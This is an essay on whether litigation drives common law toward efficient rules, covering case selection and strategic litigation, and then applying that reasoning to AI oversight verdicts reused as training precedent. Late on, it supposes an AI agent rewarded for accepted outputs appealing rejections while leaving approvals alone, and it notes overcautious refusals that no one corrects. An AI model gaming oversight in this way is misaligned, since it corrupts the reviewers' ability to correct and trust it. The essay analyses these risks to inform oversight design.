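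A claimant can also turn to a litigation funder, which pays the legal costs in return for a share of any award. This could help a farmer with a strong case and no savings, but the funder's return depends on the award, not on what the precedent is worth to other people. Suppose a funder can spend $5,000 on either of two cases, each with an even chance of success, and will receive 30% of any award. The first is a $100,000 dispute between two companies over an unpaid bill, which will change no rule. The second is a farmer's $5,000 claim, which could replace a rule that wastes $60,000. The funder expects to receive $15,000 from the first case and $750 from the second, so it will fund only the first.

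The funder might choose differently if it expected to finance many later claims under the new rule. But like the lawyers Rubin and Bailey describe, it would then value a precedent for the awards that followed, even if the rule was inefficient. So commercial funding probably solves the problem of claimants who can't pay, without doing much to direct money towards the rules that most need changing. A charity or an association could fund the farmer's case for the sake of the precedent, but someone would first have to raise the money.

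### When the parties have a contract

A repeat player has much less to gain from an inefficient rule when the parties have a contract with each other, unlike the railway and the farmers. Landes and Posner imagine a developer who loses a roll of film that a photographer brought back from Africa. A rule that made developers pay for the whole trip would be inefficient if the photographer could have prevented the loss more cheaply by taking a second roll or by warning the developer that the film was valuable. But the developer can print a limit on its liability on the order form, and the photographer will then take precautions or pay extra for special care.

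The same reasoning applies when the repeat player would benefit from the bad rule. Suppose a manufacturer can prevent injuries from its product more cheaply than its customers can, but the law makes the customers bear the losses. The manufacturer has more at stake in future cases than any customer, but Landes and Posner argue that it gains nothing by spending money to preserve that rule. If prevention costs it $2 per item and saves customers $5 in expected injuries, it can accept liability and raise its price by $4, and both will be better off. If it doesn't, competitors will make the same offer.

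Barzel adds that the parties writing a contract do not yet know what they will disagree about, so both want terms that keep later disputes cheap. When a court has to fill a gap, its decision settles the same question for others with similar contracts. So people's choices about what to write and what to litigate gradually make contract law clearer.

All of this depends on customers knowing what they are agreeing to and on courts enforcing the terms. Customers who never read the order form can't shop around for better terms. If a court refuses to enforce the developer's clause, the general rule applies and the developer has a reason to fight over it. Landes and Posner therefore expected more efficient rules in contract and commercial law than in tort. Rubin reports that Charles Rowley and Wayne Brough likewise expected contract and property law to be efficient, but not tort law.

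### How courts can limit the pressure

Even a rich litigant with large future stakes cannot change the law unless judges supply the rule he wants and other people have to live under it. Zywicki argues that whether this happens depends on how a legal system organises its courts. In his model, the demand for a favourable rule depends on V, the amount it transfers to the litigant each year, and L, the number of years it is likely to last:

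D = VL

Anything that reduces V or L makes litigation for private advantage less worthwhile.

Strong precedent increases L. Zywicki argues that English courts did not always treat a single decision as binding, and that the modern doctrine of binding precedent (stare decisis) is fairly recent. Suppose the railway's $40,000 is spread evenly over ten years, but judges follow precedent so loosely that a new rule lasts only three. Overturning the efficient rule would then save the railway $12,000. If a farmer sued over a $12,000 crop, the railway would expect to lose $5,000 by going to trial, whereas it would expect to gain $9,000 if the new rule lasted all ten years. It would therefore settle and leave the efficient rule in place.

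But weak precedent also discourages useful lawsuits. If the farmers act together and the inefficient rule is in force, a new rule that lasts three years would save them $30,000 and cost the railway $12,000. The farmers would expect to gain $10,000 from a trial and the railway would expect to lose $11,000, so the two sides would settle and the inefficient rule would stay. Zywicki's remedy therefore helps most where stakes are one-sided. Where both sides have large future stakes, it weakens the pressure to relitigate inefficient rules that Rubin relied on.

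Competition between courts and freedom of contract both reduce V, because people can avoid a bad rule by using another court or by agreeing on a different rule. For much of English history, several courts could hear the same kinds of case, and Zywicki argues that a court whose rules favoured one group would lose business to other courts. Landes and Posner describe something similar in commercial law, where the royal courts won business from medieval merchants' own courts by adopting many of those courts' rules. The royal courts could not attract merchants simply by favouring plaintiffs, because merchants would stop dealing with anyone who took disputes to a biased court.

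Strangers have no such hold over each other. If a plaintiff alone can choose the court, courts that want more cases have a reason to favour plaintiffs. If both sides must agree on the court, defendants can block efficient rules. Landes and Posner give the example of damage from sonic booms. Even if the efficient rule made aircraft owners pay, a private judge who adopted it would get no sonic boom cases, because no aircraft owner would agree to appear before him. Competition between courts therefore helps most in disputes between people who already deal with each other. Unlike the farmers beside the railway, those people can often contract around a bad rule anyway.

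Zywicki uses the change in courts to explain why the common law was once efficient and then became less so. He assumes this history for the sake of argument. If Sokol is right that most fields never moved towards efficiency, there may have been no decline to explain.

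## Cases and costs that courts do not see

The argument's fifth premise is that the cases and costs courts see reflect the costs that society bears. This premise can be false even when both sides are equally rich and have equal stakes in future cases. In Rubin's model, the railway and the farmers go to trial when the present rule wastes enough of their own money. They do not consider what the rule costs anyone else, and judges hear only about fires that lead to lawsuits.

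### Costs to people outside the case

In the original railway example, fires cost the farmers $100,000 if they bear the loss, and liability would cost the railway $40,000. Now suppose the railway would prevent fires by switching to a coal that throws few sparks but covers a nearby town in soot. The townspeople would spend $90,000 on washing and repainting, and the law gives them no claim for soot.

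| Rule in force | Cost to farmers | Cost to railway | Cost to town | Litigants' joint cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers bear the loss | $100,000 | $0 | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Railway is liable | $0 | $40,000 | $90,000 | $40,000 | $130,000 |

Liability saves the railway and the farmers a combined $60,000 but raises total cost by $30,000. With the same odds and legal costs as before, the farmers challenge the no-liability rule, the railway refuses to settle, and eventually a judge makes the railway liable. If the railway then tries to restore the old rule, the farmers will pay it to drop the challenge. Rubin's mechanism therefore brings in the costlier rule and keeps it in place. The town would be no better off if the railway and the farmers could bargain at little cost, because they would agree on the same coal.

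The result changes if the town can make the railway pay for the soot. Liability for sparks would then cost the railway $130,000 in all, more than the farmers lose without it. The farmers' challenge would end in a settlement, and the liability rule would go to trial instead. So the problem arises when the people harmed cannot sue, or lose too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile. They could send the judge a friend-of-the-court brief about the soot, but that would not give either litigant a reason to bring the case.

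Courts also turn some people away. To sue in an American federal court, a person needs standing, which roughly means a concrete injury of their own. *Hard Cases Make Bad Law?* (Shahshahani, 2021) discusses a 2013 case in which lawyers, human rights advocates and media organisations challenged a law that widened government surveillance. The Supreme Court held that they lacked standing because the prospect that the government would monitor them was too speculative. Critics complained that the surveillance might continue for years before any court examined it.

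Shahshahani points out that courts will go on making law about searches and privacy, but mostly in cases where a defendant wants to keep evidence out of his criminal trial. Groups without standing still have to live under the law made in those cases. A judge who rules for privacy in such a case may have to let a guilty person go, so she is less likely to do it. For instance, in cases about suspects who had confided in undercover informants, American courts developed the rule that people have no protected privacy in what they voluntarily tell others. The Supreme Court later applied that rule to everyone's bank records.

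### How the rule in force shapes the evidence

Even people who can sue may give judges a misleading picture, as the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argued in a 1992 article, "Bias in the Evolution of Legal Rules". In Rubin's summary, judges see only a biased sample of potential cases, and the sample depends on the rules already in force, so judges cannot move the law towards efficiency even if they want to.

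The bias builds up in steps. The present rule changes what people do, which determines who is harmed and therefore who sues. The judge then uses those lawsuits to work out what the rule should be, and her new rule changes what people do next.

Suppose a district has 100 kilns, each next to a different farmer's hay. Without a spark screen, a kiln has a 10% chance each year of burning $1,000 worth of hay. A screen prevents all fires. It costs $30 a year on the 80 modern kilns but $150 on the 20 old ones, whose chimneys need rebuilding to hold it. Any farmer can avoid the danger by moving his hay, which costs him $50 a year.

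If kiln owners are liable, the owners of modern kilns fit screens, while the owners of old kilns find it cheaper to pay for fires. The total cost is $4,400 a year, excluding legal costs. About two fires happen each year, all from old kilns. In every case that reaches her, the judge learns that a screen would have cost $150 and that the farmer could have moved his hay for $50. She wants an efficient rule, and the farmers seem able to prevent the damage more cheaply, so she ends liability. Kiln owners then have no reason to fit screens, all 100 farmers move their hay, and the total cost rises to $5,000.

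The judge was right about every kiln she saw. If she had known about the modern ones, she could have ended liability for the old kilns only, and the total would have fallen to $3,400. She is unlikely to discover her mistake, because once all the farmers have moved their hay, there are no fires and no lawsuits.

Hadfield's claim is that courts see a biased sample of cases. If they do, every judge who wants efficiency makes the same mistake. Hearing 200 cases instead of 20 would not help, because they would all involve old kilns. A judge who tossed a coin would do better, since she would keep the better rule half the time. Biased judges are a different problem, because a legal system can replace judges who favour kiln owners, and Gennaioli and Shleifer expect the biases of different judges to offset one another over time.

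This makes the objection more damaging to Posner than to Rubin. Posner's argument requires judges to know which rule is efficient, whereas in Rubin's they can be indifferent as long as the litigants know what the rule costs them. The farmers know what it costs to move their hay. If they organised and the waste was large enough to justify a trial, they could challenge the no-liability rule, but one of them would first have to leave his hay beside a kiln and wait for it to burn.

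Judges can probably move towards efficiency in some cases. A farmer's lawyer could call a witness to testify about modern kilns if enough money was at stake to justify the fee. *The Quality of Law* (Hadfield, 2006) later modelled how courts learn from such evidence. In this model, defendants know things about their own circumstances that a court can learn only if the defendants pay to present them. As evidence and arguments build up, later courts make fewer mistakes. Judges begin to adapt a rule only if presenting evidence costs less than the amount at stake, they have enough to gain from doing so, and courts already know enough to avoid frequent errors. To keep the model simple, Hadfield left out the effect of rules on people's activities, which was the source of bias in the earlier article.

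Hadfield also contrasted courts with legislatures, which can in principle investigate everyone a rule affects. A legislative committee could send someone to inspect all 100 kilns without waiting for a fire, though it might choose not to, and the kiln owners might lobby it.

Judges' rulings can also become biased because the losing side chooses whether to appeal. In a model by the political scientist Ryan Hubert, all the judges are unbiased, but a trial judge may still make systematically biased decisions because she anticipates which decisions litigants will appeal. This could happen, for example, if a railway appealed every loss and farmers never appealed theirs.

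### Why trials cluster around doubtful cases

Settlement further distorts the sample of cases that courts see. Seven years after George Priest's article on efficient rules, he and the economist Benjamin Klein argued in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) that the parties settle disputes when they can predict the outcome, so the cases that go to trial are mostly ones that could go either way.

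Suppose a court scores each kiln owner's care from 0 to 100 and holds him liable for a fire if he scores below 50. There are 100 fires, spread evenly over the scale, and both sides can estimate the score to within five points. An owner who scores 20 knows he will lose, so he settles, and a farmer whose neighbour scores 90 drops his case because he knows he can't win. Only the cases between 45 and 55 are in doubt. Some of those go to trial, and farmers win about half of the trials.

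Now suppose the law becomes much stricter, and owners are liable if they score below 80. If every dispute went to trial, farmers would win 80% of them instead of 50%. But owners who score 60 know they will lose, and they settle too. The doubtful cases are now those between 75 and 85, so farmers still win about half the trials.

Priest and Klein predicted that plaintiffs' win rate at trial will approach 50%, whatever the legal standard, as both sides get better at predicting the result. This requires that both sides have the same amount at stake and that neither has better information than the other. If the farmers and kiln owners could estimate scores only to within 30 points, the doubtful cases under the stricter standard would run from 50 to 100. Farmers would then win 60% of trials if all these cases were equally likely to be tried.

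Unequal stakes also move the rate away from 50%. A kiln owner who expects many similar claims will settle the cases he might well lose and take the others to trial, so farmers will win fewer than half the trials.

Nobody had formally proved these predictions until Lee and Klerman (2016). They distinguished six hypotheses that readers might reasonably attribute to Priest and Klein and proved four of them under Priest and Klein's own assumptions, including that the win rate approaches 50% as the parties predict outcomes more accurately.

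The general claim that litigated cases are not a random sample of disputes has held up better than the prediction of a 50% win rate. Klerman and Lee (2025) reach that conclusion about litigated cases in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, which reviews four decades of research. The general claim holds in nearly all models of litigation, and a large body of evidence supports it, but most other models do not predict a 50% win rate.

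Shavell showed that selection could produce any win rate. Gelbach (2016) found that this holds generally, even when both sides predict the outcome very accurately and agree with each other. A researcher who finds that farmers win 30% of their trials therefore can't tell from that figure whether the law is harsh to farmers or whether kiln owners are settling the cases they would lose.

Changes in the win rate may be more informative. Schweizer (2016), in *Litigated Cases*, notes that Klerman and Lee had found selection to have only partial effects under plausible conditions. When the parties' estimates were rough, for example, raising the standard from 50 to 80 raised the farmers' win rate from 50% to 60%. A researcher might correctly infer that the law had become stricter, but she could not tell whether it had become more efficient, because the win rate depends on how cases are distributed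 around the standard and not on whether the standard is efficient.

Priest and Klein's theory also poses a problem for Priest's 1977 argument. An inefficient rule may raise the stakes, but higher stakes lead to a trial only if the two sides disagree about who will win. If both sides know the rule and expect judges to follow it, they settle. How often people litigate a rule therefore depends on how uncertain it is as well as how wasteful it is, so a vague rule that wastes little could reach court more often than a clear rule that wastes a lot.

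### Choosing a case for its facts

The sample of cases discussed so far is a by-product of parties pursuing their own interests, but some litigants choose cases in order to change the law. A railway facing ten claims can settle nine and fight the one in which the farmer stacked his hay beside the track. Lawyers who want to overturn a rule can look for a sympathetic client. NC State's *‘Litigant Shopping’ For Supreme Court Cases Can Backfire* (2024) describes a challenge to gun restrictions in which the attorneys found a Black grandmother to be the plaintiff, although people associate the cause with conservative white men.

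Sympathetic facts matter because a court that settles the dispute in front of it also makes a rule for everyone else. Shahshahani models a court that knows the best available rule and would like to adopt it, but also cares who wins the present case. Suppose kiln owners have to pay for any hay that burns within a certain distance of the kiln, and the best distance is 50 yards. A farmer whose hay burned 60 yards away will be ruined if he loses. The law cannot consider his hardship, perhaps because a rule that depended on each farmer's finances would be too hard to apply. If the court wants him to win, it has to set the distance at 60 yards for everybody.

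The court will do this if it cares more about his case than about a 10-yard error in the law. A ruined farmer whose hay was 90 yards away is less likely to win, because the court would have to accept a 40-yard error. But if he does win, the law will be much worse. So close cases are more likely to produce bad law, but the errors are smaller.

Shahshahani then adds an impact litigator, a lawyer who cares about the rule and not who wins the case. She sees one case and can bring it or turn it down. If she turns it down, the court decides the law in a case chosen at random. The court's decision is final, unlike in the models where later judges can reverse it. The table converts the results to a scale of 100 yards.

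| Who chooses the case | Average distance from the 50-yard rule |
|---|---|
| Nobody (a random case) | 2.1 yards |
| Litigator who wants 50 yards | 0.3 yards |
| Litigator who wants 100 yards | 1.2 yards |

Even the litigator who wants 100 yards improves the law. She turns down cases that would lower the distance below 50 yards, such as one with a destitute kiln owner, which prevents about half of the bad decisions. She brings the cases that would raise it above 50, but also every case that would leave it at exactly 50, because a random case would on average be no better for her.

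This depends on her being able to turn down only a few cases. In a second version of the model, she can turn down several cases before a random one decides the law. To simplify the mathematics, each case sets the legal distance at the distance in its own facts, so a random case misses the best rule by 25 yards on average. A litigator who wants 80 yards and can turn down one case reduces the expected error to about 24 yards. If she can turn down two, the error rises to about 26. If there were no limit, she would get almost exactly 80 yards, an error of 30.

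A litigator who wants 70 yards never does this kind of damage, because even if she gets her way the error is only 20 yards. In general, a powerful litigator makes the law worse than random selection would if the rule she wants is more than 25 yards from the best one. At an intermediate target of about 75 yards, extra choice helps at first and then does harm, but the law stays better than it would be with random cases.

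Shahshahani's real example is *Javins v. First National Realty Corp.*, a 1970 decision by a federal appeals court in Washington. The court held that a tenant's duty to pay rent depends on whether the landlord keeps the home fit to live in. A publicly funded legal services office started the litigation and picked a sympathetic lead plaintiff, and the lawyers brought bags of dead mice and roaches to the courtroom. The lawyers influenced landlord and tenant law but did not control it, because ordinary private disputes continued to reach the courts. Shahshahani thinks that even people who did not share the lawyers' wider aims could welcome the result, since it makes little sense for a tenant to owe full rent to a landlord who has not met his own obligations. But critics argue that reforms like this one raise rents and reduce the supply of housing, so it is hard to judge whether the new rule was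 an improvement.

The model also assumes that the court already knows the best rule, so a sympathetic case can only distract it. Shahshahani accepts that judges can sometimes learn from such cases. In 1842, an injured coach driver sued the man who had supplied the defective coach. The court refused his claim because the supplier's contract was with someone else, and one of the judges warned that hard cases tend to introduce bad law. Later courts abandoned that rule, possibly because judges had seen the harm it did in cases like the driver's. A lawyer who picks a case for its striking facts may therefore be showing the court a harm that it would otherwise miss.

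### Precedents as labelled examples

In Shahshahani's model, a court changes its own rule to help someone, but choosing cases can distort the law even if the highest court never does this. *A Machine Learning Theory Perspective on Strategic Litigation* (Dutz, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compares precedents to the labelled examples that teach a machine-learning program to classify new ones. In the paper's model, a high court decides each case according to a fixed view of the law, and lower courts have to infer a rule from its past decisions. A strategic litigator knows the high court's view and how the lower courts learn, and she chooses which cases to add to the precedents.

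In the simplest version, only one fact matters, and lower courts follow the most similar precedent. Suppose the high court thinks kiln owners should pay for hay that burns within 50 yards. So far it has decided for a farmer whose hay was 40 yards away and against another whose hay was 100 yards away. Lower courts therefore hold kiln owners liable up to 70 yards, the midpoint. The table shows what happens if a litigator brings one or two more cases.

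| Case added | High court's decision | Lower courts' new limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 70 yards |
| Hay at 52 yards | Farmer loses | 46 yards |
| Hay at 48 yards | Farmer wins | 74 yards |
| Both | One loses, one wins | 50 yards |

The high court has decided every case correctly by its own standards, but a single well-chosen fire case can move the lower courts' limit to almost anywhere between 45 and 75 yards.

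A litigator can even benefit from bringing a case she knows she will lose. Suppose she wants a limit of 55 yards, and the only fire she can litigate is the one at 52. She thinks this farmer should win, and she knows the high court will rule against him. But his defeat moves the limit from 70 yards to 46, which is nine yards from her goal instead of fifteen.

The litigator may later regret bringing the 52-yard case. Once the high court has ruled against a farmer at 52 yards, no later victory can raise the limit above 51, because farmers win only within 50 yards. If she had waited for a fire at 70 yards, that farmer's defeat would have put the limit at exactly 55. Dutz and colleagues show that choosing the most useful case at each step can cause such permanent errors. In some situations, every available case would take the litigator further from her goal if she brought it alone, but bringing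 several together would achieve it. Dutz and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the best set of cases when one fact matters.

Real cases have more than one relevant fact, such as the distance to the hay and the strength of the wind. For these, Dutz and colleagues assume that lower courts draw a straight boundary between the cases plaintiffs won and the cases they lost, as far as possible from the nearest case on each side. A litigator who can find a case with any facts she likes then needs only two cases to establish exactly the rule she wants, even if it differs from the high court's. But her rule must weigh the facts in broadly the same direction as the high court's, and no existing precedent can contradict it or lie too close to its boundary.

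Dutz and colleagues also consider new judges who join the high court and disagree with some of its old decisions. These judges overturn a precedent only when they decide a new case and find that no rule of the permitted kind fits all the decisions, and then they discard no more than they have to. If there are d relevant facts, the litigator can remove the precedents that obstruct her and establish her rule with at most 2d + 1 cases. With two facts, such as distance and wind, that is at most five cases. In the one-fact version, she can remove an old precedent only by bringing a new case with exactly the same facts.

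In this model, better judges do not improve the law until somebody brings them a case that conflicts with the old decisions. Rubin and Priest would agree that change depends on litigants. But here the litigator's goal determines which precedents the court reconsiders, and nothing connects that goal with efficiency.

The litigator in this model has unusual advantages. She knows for certain how the high court will rule, she pays nothing to bring a case, and nobody else is bringing cases at the same time. The high court also gives no reasons for its decisions. If it wrote that liability ends at 50 yards, the lower courts would have nothing left to infer, and the litigator's choice of fire would not matter. Real opinions usually fall between a bare verdict and an exact rule, so the choice of case probably matters most when judges give little explanation. Dutz and colleagues caution that we may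 not be able to learn anything about American courts from such a simple model.

They leave competition between litigators to later work. Competition would help in the 50-yard example. If an association of kiln owners brought the case at 52 yards, the farmers could bring the one at 48 in response, and the lower courts would then apply the high court's rule. But someone on the farmers' side would have to be looking for a fire at 48 yards and have the money to take the case to the high court. If nobody brings that case, the limit stays at 46.

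## Applying the argument to AI oversight judgments

Some AI systems learn what they may say or do much as the lower courts in Dutz and colleagues' model infer a rule from decided cases. A program can check whether AI-written code passes its tests, but a person or another model has to judge whether a reply to a complaint was fair or advice was sound. The recorded verdict is an oversight judgment, and developers often reuse it.

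Suppose a café owner asks an AI assistant whether he can deduct the cost of a new home kitchen on his taxes, and the assistant wrongly tells him that he can. A rater who doesn't know tax law finds the answer clear and friendly and marks it acceptable. If the developer stores that judgment, it will influence the answers other people get, as a precedent would.

Developers can reuse verdicts in training, as written guidance or as worked examples. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes Constitutional AI, an Anthropic training method in which a model judges which of two responses better follows a principle drawn at random from a written list. Those judgments then steer the assistant's training. *CyberJurors* (2026) simulates rulings on e-commerce disputes. In it, a language model turns the decisions and reasons of 17 human jurors into general guidelines,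 drawing on older guidelines when it writes new ones.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, measured how much the recorded verdicts in example cases affect a language model's decisions. They gave models a written policy on refunds or similar claims, a borderline request, and three past cases almost identical to it, and told them to decide by applying the policy to the facts. On nine policies paraphrased from real ones, changing only the recorded verdicts from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate of one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, by about 42 percentage points. It approved one request for a refund on a computer game in none of six tries with the "deny" verdicts and in all six with the "approve" verdicts.

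The effect was much smaller when the past cases resembled a different request under the same policy, falling from 43 points to 9 in a separate run. So a wrong verdict about the café owner's kitchen would probably spread to other requests about home kitchens, but much less to requests about company cars.

### Proposals for AI case law

Several researchers have proposed treating such verdicts as case law. Their work is part of legal alignment, which *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) defines as designing AI systems to operate according to legal rules, principles and methods.

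In *Case Law Grounding*, an early proposal first circulated in 2023, Chen and Zhang (2025) describe a process in which a person or a language model retrieves similar past cases, marks each as a precedent or as not applicable, and adopts the verdict that the chosen precedents support. They tested it on moderating comments in three Reddit communities and on rating toxic posts for two groups of people. In four of these five groups, the process matched the group's known verdicts more often than applying written rules did, by 16 to 23 percentage points for human reviewers and 21 to 33 for language models. Human reviewers in those four groups improved only when the precedents they had chosen determined the verdict. When they read the precedents and then decided freely, they did no better than with written rules.

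Binding precedents help only if they are right. Chen and Zhang treat past verdicts as "a reliable source of truth". A reviewer can find that an old verdict doesn't apply, much as a court distinguishes a case, but the process has no step for overturning a verdict.

Abiri (2024) does provide for this in *Public Constitutional AI*. He imagines a public constitution for AI and a court to interpret it. Anyone who believes an AI system has violated a principle could file a case, and the rulings would go into a public repository that developers use to train later models. People who dislike an AI's decision could argue that the precedents behind it were wrongly decided. As in the common law, change would depend on who chooses to complain, and Abiri expects companies, civil society groups, citizens and social movements to bring most of the cases.

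Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, also compares training data to precedent, but he argues that alignment based on cases needs "meta-level oversight" to correct it, ideally through public deliberation about how models extend old cases to new ones. He compares this to Congress passing a law to override a court decision, which it can do without waiting for a new lawsuit.

The newest of these proposals concerns written principles instead of individual verdicts. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, suggest that a country developing its own AI model should mark each provision of the model's constitution as settled, contested or deliberately left open. Any participant could propose marking a provision as contested, but would have to show that the disagreement survives informed discussion, is held by a group rather than just by individuals, and concerns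 values rather than facts. A deliberative body would reconsider contested provisions at every scheduled review. The constitution would also keep the minority's wording, which a later review could adopt. A group that lost the argument would therefore start the next review with a draft already in the document, an advantage that a farmer who loses a case against the railway does not get.

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a different trigger. Models from several vendors classify the same conversations using one set of written definitions. When they disagree, a tool traces the disagreement to a particular section of the definitions and drafts a correction for a person to review.

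None of these proposals relies on people contesting bad verdicts more often than good ones. Abiri's court might produce that pattern, but he does not argue that it would. The last two proposals reopen things more often when there is disagreement, but a verdict can be wrong without anyone disagreeing with it. Applying Rubin and Priest's premises to oversight judgments is therefore an inference, and the reopening rates in the examples that follow are hypothetical.

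### Who notices a bad verdict

The first premise requires bad verdicts to be contested more often than good ones. This seems likely when a mistake costs a particular person money and that person knows it. Customers will often complain when an AI wrongly denies their refund claims. They will keep quiet when it wrongly approves them, but the company can see the payments in its accounts. Some customers will also contest correct denials, though, so the difference in rates may be modest.

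The café owner has no reason to complain, because he thinks he has had good news. He may discover the mistake if the tax authority audits him two years later, but he will blame the assistant's answer because he doesn't know that the rater's verdict exists. He could challenge the answer in Abiri's court, but someone would still have to connect it to the verdict, and Abiri acknowledges that the reasoning behind an individual AI decision is often inscrutable.

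A verdict used in training may also do a little harm to thousands of people, none of whom loses enough to investigate. The farmers along the railway were in the same position before they organised, but they knew their crops had burned, while people harmed by a verdict may not know they have lost anything.

Wrongly strict verdicts can also go unnoticed because they prevent the cases that would reveal the mistake. Suppose raters decide that an assistant should never discuss the dose of a common medicine, although it could do so safely. Once training has made the assistant refuse, it gives no more answers about doses for raters to judge, and people who want to know will look elsewhere. Similarly, the farmers who moved their hay left the judge without any fires to learn from.

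### Whether reviewers are good enough

Reopening a verdict helps only if the second judgment is better than the first. Reviewers who are right more than half the time may not be accurate enough. If good and bad verdicts are equally likely to be reopened, the share of good verdicts will eventually match the reviewers' accuracy, just as the law comes to match judges' opinions. If 80% of the original verdicts were good and reviewers are right 60% of the time, repeated review would lower the share of good verdicts to 60%, so it would be better to leave the verdicts alone.

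Reviewers' accuracy depends on the cases. In Yao and colleagues' study, three people independently judged 20 of the past cases from the written policies and then agreed on a verdict for each. All 20 verdicts matched what the cases' author had intended, but he had written those cases to fall on one side or the other. If Priest and Klein's reasoning carries over, people will mostly contest doubtful verdicts, and reviewers will be wrong more often about those.

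Using models as reviewers is much cheaper, but they can make their own mistakes. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports an experiment with the Polish examination for members of a national appeals board. When a language model graded written judgments, its grades differed substantially from those of the human examiners. The models in that experiment are now well behind the best available, so its results are weak evidence of how accurate a model reviewer would be today.

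The reviewer can miss the same errors as the first judge, and better models may not solve this problem. *Improving Labeling Consistency* notes that models from the same family share biases, so their agreement doesn't show that a definition is clear. For the same reason, a model that approved the café owner's answer will probably approve it again on review. Reviewers then correct few of the bad verdicts they see, even if their average accuracy is high.

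### What happens to a verdict that survives

In Rubin and Priest's models, a failed challenge changes nothing. In AI systems, whether it changes anything depends on how the developer stores and uses the verdicts. *VERDICT* (2026), a system for predicting legal judgments, stores each short rule with a confidence value and the precedents that support it. A developer could easily let the confidence rise each time a rule survives a challenge, which would make the rule harder to overturn, as Landes and Posner feared for precedents.

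This kind of entrenchment requires the majority of past decisions to get more than its proportional weight. It was unclear whether judges weigh decisions this way, but AI systems may do so by design. Caputo argues that a model generally reproduces the majority view in its training data. In case law grounding, the verdict follows the consensus of the chosen precedents.

Suppose 100 stored verdicts bear on home kitchens and 60 of them are bad. For each new question, a system draws 15 of the 100 at random and follows the majority. It will reach the bad verdict about 79% of the time, and if it stores its own decisions, the bad majority will grow. A successful contest that corrects one of the 60 lowers the rate only to about 76%. To stop this growth, reviewers would have to correct at least ten of the bad verdicts before many new decisions were stored.

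They could do this faster by tracing verdicts. Chen and Zhang's process records which precedents supported each decision, so if a reviewer overturns one verdict, the developer could find and reopen every later verdict that relied on it. When a court overrules a precedent, by contrast, the people who lost under it don't automatically get a new hearing.

Correcting what a model has already learned in training is harder. Abiri thinks continually retraining deployed models would be technically and economically impossible, so he expects new rulings to shape later models. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), which tested three legal chatbots on 60 contract-law cases, suggests that even newer models may lag behind changes in the law. The chatbots got between 80% and 100% right on two sets of older questions, but between 50% and 70% on the ten that involved a 2018 change to a statute and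 related new rulings. The study attributes this to "precedent overfitting", meaning that the older cases have too much influence, but it could not establish the cause. Ten questions is also a small sample, and they may have been harder than the others.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking each action of an AI agent against the statutes and court decisions in force at that moment. The agent would not have to unlearn an overturned rule, because the reversal would take effect with its next action, as it does for trial judges when their state's highest court changes a rule.

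### Who can contest most often

The developer is the obvious repeat player. Each verdict can affect how its next model behaves and sells, while the café owner cares about one tax return. The developer also has the records and staff who can read them, and it usually decides which verdicts to re-examine. Even if it acts in good faith, its staff will naturally investigate a verdict that makes the assistant annoying to use before one that makes it pleasant to use but wrong.

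*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes some protection against this. A company would have an appeal unit structurally separate from the rest of its organisation, with an outside ombudsman, tribunal or regulator above it. It would also publish a register of appeals, their outcomes and any rule changes that followed. The register could also show how often people challenge each kind of decision, which is hard to learn from courts, but it would not show which unchallenged decisions were wrong.

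Organised users can also contest verdicts often, and some may want to make them worse. Beltoft and colleagues simulated their process with half of the citizens acting in bad faith. The constitution stayed stable as long as well-intentioned people held 75% of the seats on the deliberative body, so the protection came from these reviewers. This result is encouraging about deliberate sabotage, but a stable constitution could keep a bad provision as easily as a good one, and well-meaning reviewers can be wrong about what is harmful.

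If a developer let models contest oversight judgments, contesting would take almost no effort, because an AI agent can write appeals much faster than a person can. If training had rewarded the agent for getting its outputs accepted, it would presumably contest rejections and leave approvals alone, whether or not they were correct. The same would happen if a company used agents to appeal on its behalf. Reviewers would then see many correct rejections and very few mistaken approvals.

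### Errors that suit everyone present

Everyone involved in the café owner's case is satisfied, because he likes the answer, the rater has finished a task, and the developer has a happy customer. But the person who loses may be another taxpayer, or the café owner himself in two years, and neither is present when the rater decides. The town that the railway covered in soot was also harmed without taking part in the decision.

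Verdicts of this kind can enter training data in large numbers without anyone disputing them. Beltoft and colleagues note that training a model on people's preferences between answers also passes on those people's biases. If raters prefer confident answers, they will wrongly approve many of them, and most users who receive those answers will share the preference.

Triggers based on disagreement will often miss these errors. The procedure in *Living constitutions* excludes disputes that evidence could settle, so it could not mark the kitchen question as contested even if someone objected. That is reasonable for a constitution, but some other process then has to catch false answers. Comparing models from different vendors would do better if one of them knew the tax rule, but it would miss the error if they had all learned to approve answers that sound helpful.

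Good verdicts can be unpopular. Suppose a careful rater marks an answer unacceptable because the assistant gave firm tax advice without asking about the user's circumstances. If that verdict stands, the assistant will ask more questions, users will find the questions tiresome, and some will switch to a competitor. The developer has good reason to contest the verdict, and users may support it in doing so. In this situation, people contest good verdicts more often than bad ones.

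### Two long-run results

The steady-state formula for legal rules can show how much this matters for verdicts. It gives the long-run ratio of good to bad verdicts as the rate at which bad verdicts are reopened divided by the rate at which good ones are, multiplied by the odds that a review is right.

In the first example, people notice errors and dislike them. Each period, they get 30% of bad verdicts and 10% of good ones reopened, and reviewers are right 80% of the time. Bad verdicts are therefore three times as likely to be reopened, and reviewers are four times as likely to be right as wrong, so good verdicts eventually outnumber bad ones 12 to 1.

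In the second system, bad verdicts please the people who can contest them, and good verdicts burden them. Users get only 2% of bad verdicts reopened, while the developer gets 30% of good ones reopened. Reviewers are right 60% of the time, perhaps because they find the pleasing answers persuasive too. The ratio of good to bad verdicts is now 1/15 × 1.5, or 0.1, so there are 10 bad verdicts for every good one.

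The table follows 1,000 verdicts in each system, of which 800 are good at the start.

| | People notice and dislike errors | Errors please and good verdicts cost |
|---|---|---|
| Good verdicts at the start | 800 | 800 |
| After one period | 832 | 706 |
| After five periods | 896 | 440 |
| In the long run | 923 (92%) | 91 (9%) |

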